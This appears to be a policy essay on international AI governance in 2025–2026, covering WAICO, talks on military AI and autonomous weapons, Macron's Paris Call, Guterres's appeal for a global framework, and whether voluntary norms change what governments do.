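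The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is more formal. China's premier proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent organisation that promotes cooperation and the "beneficial, safe and fair" development of AI. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). By November, China's legislature had ratified the agreement and the Chinese government counted 38 founding members after others signed, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

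The ministry's spokesman said that China would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building in the Global South. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists wider access to AI technologies and services among WAICO's objectives. Nothing public shows that members must report accidents, test their models or refrain from any kind of attack. So although a treaty created WAICO, the organization does not yet seem to restrict what its members do with AI.

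Participants at the July forum called the organisation more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also complained that few African countries had joined, but *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) reports ten African founders. The criticism about commitments is fair so far, but many governments want access to AI governance. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, had no part in seven major AI governance initiatives.

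WAICO also operates outside the UN, which is in tension with China's own argument that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Chinese officials can answer that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter and that Guterres attended the signing. Mills adds that China continued to back UN-centred rules in its Xiong'an Vision, a policy statement of October 2026.

The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories, including the European Union, after a summit in June. It aims to secure supplies of chips and the minerals that go into them, and none of the three risks is its main subject. Some forum participants feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would divide the world into two camps. Kazakhstan has joined both, so governments need not yet choose between them.

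### Military AI

Three summits have each produced an international text on military AI, and a fourth text is an American declaration. In The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible use. The Seoul summit in September 2024 produced a more detailed blueprint, which the United States endorsed but China did not. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present backed a list of principles, and neither the United States nor China did so.

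China and the United States became less supportive as the texts became more specific, though a new American administration also viewed such documents differently. The American declaration of 2023 covers several dangers that could lead to miscalculation. It asks armed forces to train people to recognise a system's limits and avoid over-trusting it, and to be able to switch off any system that behaves unexpectedly. More than 50 countries endorsed it, but China did not. An early draft also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the American government removed that sentence from the final version.

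In late 2025, more than 110 countries supported a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia voted against it. Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over nuclear use only a year earlier, so the American vote does not show that the US government opposes such control. Nuclear powers often resist instructions from countries without nuclear weapons, even on points they accept among themselves. A joint statement by the United States and China was easier to obtain than their support for a UN resolution.

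The talks with the best chance of producing binding rules concern autonomous weapons, which find, select and attack targets without human intervention. On 21 November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which include the United States, China and Russia, told a group of experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. The parties will decide afterwards whether it should be legally binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

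The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the parties chose "elaborate" because some objected to "negotiate". The American delegation wanted voluntary norms, and the Russian delegation argued that existing law was enough. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules, but each decision required the consent of all 128 parties.

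China's position could weaken a wider agreement without blocking it. In 2022 China proposed banning only weapons that are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve beyond human expectations. No commander would want such weapons, so banning only those would have little effect.

Even a strong treaty would leave out many causes of misreading. It would cover a drone that chooses its own target, but probably not a decision-support system that gives a commander a false warning of attack, since a person would still give the order.

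In 1995 the same forum banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely, and both China and the United States later joined the ban. Countries gave up little, because other weapons could do the same job. Autonomous drones are far more useful, so the laser ban gives limited reason to expect a similar agreement on them. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites The Guardian's report that the forum has made no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The forum's members did, however, agree in 2003 on rules for clearing unexploded munitions.

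### The Paris Call, which neither power signed

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, most of them by video, to agree on a declaration about advanced AI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies. Macron said two weeks later that 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed but Google and Meta did not.

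Much of the declaration is close to what Bessent wants from the AI Dialogue. The signatories plan to develop common ways of testing frontier models, especially for hacking, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control. They also promise to promptly share information about serious cyber and AI incidents. Companies commit to being able to shut down models under their control, including during training. Developers also acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards from open-weight models. The declaration does not cover false content or military decisions.

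Neither government appears to have explained why it did not sign, so their reasons have to be inferred. Bessent took part in the meeting, which suggests that the United States objected to signing rather than to the subject. The declaration calls for independent evaluation and strict compliance with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities. But since June, American policy has relied on companies volunteering models for government review up to 30 days before release, and the president's order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Trump's objections to global rules would have made signing even harder.

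The Chinese government had no general objection to joining a French-led declaration on AI, since it had signed another one in February 2025, which the United States refused to sign. But the Paris Call was more intrusive. It promises outside evaluation of models and confidential channels for whistleblowers, which the Chinese government might see as a way for foreigners to learn about Chinese laboratories. Chinese officials may also have seen the text as rules written for others, because it was drafted around the concerns of Western companies. No Chinese company appears on the published list.

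OpenAI and Anthropic made their own promises, so the US government's absence matters less in their case. Outsiders can check whether the companies publish test results and report accidents. But the companies promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on dangerous abilities. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration was too weak.

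Macron has suggested strengthening it by making acceptance of its principles a condition of access to markets. The European Union already does something similar by law. The transparency rules in its AI Act, which took effect in August 2026, apply to foreign companies that sell AI in Europe and require labels on much AI-made content. China has labelling rules too. Two large markets can therefore influence how companies elsewhere treat false content, even without a worldwide agreement.

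Macron's declaration was also one of several competing texts. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries had called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, but France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The Paris Call mentions that appeal as earlier groundwork. If each group defines an incident differently, a company could end up sending different reports about the same accident to several offices.

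### Guterres's appeal

Guterres asked governments on 23 November to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He made the appeal at the end of the Bridgetown summit, which the UN and Barbados co-hosted. He wants common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and support so that every country can apply the measures. He also wants countries to share information about near misses, such as an agent that reached the internet but did no damage.

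In a speech to the Security Council the next day, he linked his appeal to the dangers of AI in nuclear command, cyberspace and the spread of falsehoods. He argued that "parties that cannot agree on what is real cannot agree on peace", in the words of Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His framework could in principle cover more of the three risks than any existing measure.

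At the General Assembly's annual gathering, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI in 2026, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But these speeches don't commit the leaders to anything. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline. A body with power to inspect laboratories would need the consent of the two countries that have most of them, and one of those governments has rejected global control of AI outright.

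A realistic version for 2027 would do less. Governments could agree on a standard incident report, name a contact to receive it, and let the scientific panel study anonymous records of near misses. Small countries would get warnings they do not get now, and neither the United States nor China would have to open its laboratories to foreign inspectors. One participant at the July forum compared the UN's best role to that of an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing players instead of creating new ones.

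### Do voluntary texts change what governments do?

The best historical case for voluntary texts comes from Cold War Europe. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other countries promised three weeks' notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. The promise was not legally binding. In Stockholm in 1986, the same countries lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to six weeks, and accepted inspections that a host could not refuse. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk the following year.

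Practice made it easier to agree to inspections in 1986. Officers had already learned to send notices and watch each other's exercises, and governments had found that doing so did not weaken them. Habit alone did not produce the inspections, though, because the Soviet Union also had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations. A similar path for AI might begin with incident reports and move on to joint investigations, but AI models are much harder to see than tanks.

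Norms can also give victims a shared standard. When the European Union blamed hackers in China in July 2021 for an attack on Microsoft's email software, it said they had violated norms that all UN members had endorsed. Without the norms, the EU could still have complained, but other governments could more easily have treated the attack as normal spying. Several countries can make this kind of accusation together, and it does some damage to the reputation of the accused.

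Critics can argue that that penalty seems to matter little. In December 2015, months after experts from Russia and other countries had agreed on the infrastructure norm, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. The American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. Governments may also promise only what they already planned to do. If a country with no wish to attack hospitals promises not to attack them, its later restraint is not evidence that the promise worked.

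Guterres shares part of this doubt. He said in September that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem. Making an agreement legally binding is not a complete remedy either. The Soviet Union ran a secret germ-weapons programme in violation of a binding treaty that had no inspectors. Whether governments can see what others are doing, and have a reason to care if others object, may matter more than an agreement's legal status.

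### Evidence that would decide it

The Paris Call offers an unusually good test because some leading companies signed and others did not. Researchers could record how quickly OpenAI and Anthropic disclose serious incidents over the next year, and compare them with Google and Meta. They should compare changes, since the signatories may have been more open to begin with. Suppose the signatories reported 60 percent of known incidents within a week before the declaration and 80 percent afterwards, while the others went from 40 to 60 percent. The estimated effect would be zero:

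(80 − 60) − (60 − 40) = 0

Both groups improved by 20 points, so something other than the declaration probably caused the improvement, perhaps public pressure after the summer's accidents. If the others had stayed at 40 percent, the declaration would look much more useful. Four companies are too few for a firm answer, and researchers would know only about incidents that eventually came to light.

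Researchers could test the cyber norms by comparing attacks on targets that the norms protect with attacks on similar targets that they do not. If public accusations made states avoid attacking power grids and computer emergency response teams, those attacks should fall relative to ordinary spying on companies. A fall in both would suggest that hackers had become less active or better at hiding. Secret records would be more convincing, especially any showing that officials cancelled an operation because it would break a norm, but governments rarely release them.

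Armed forces write rules for buying and using weapons, and some publish them. If the United States or China changed its rules to match the draft from the Geneva talks before any treaty took effect, and the change ruled out a weapon that commanders wanted, that would be strong evidence that a voluntary text can restrain a major power.
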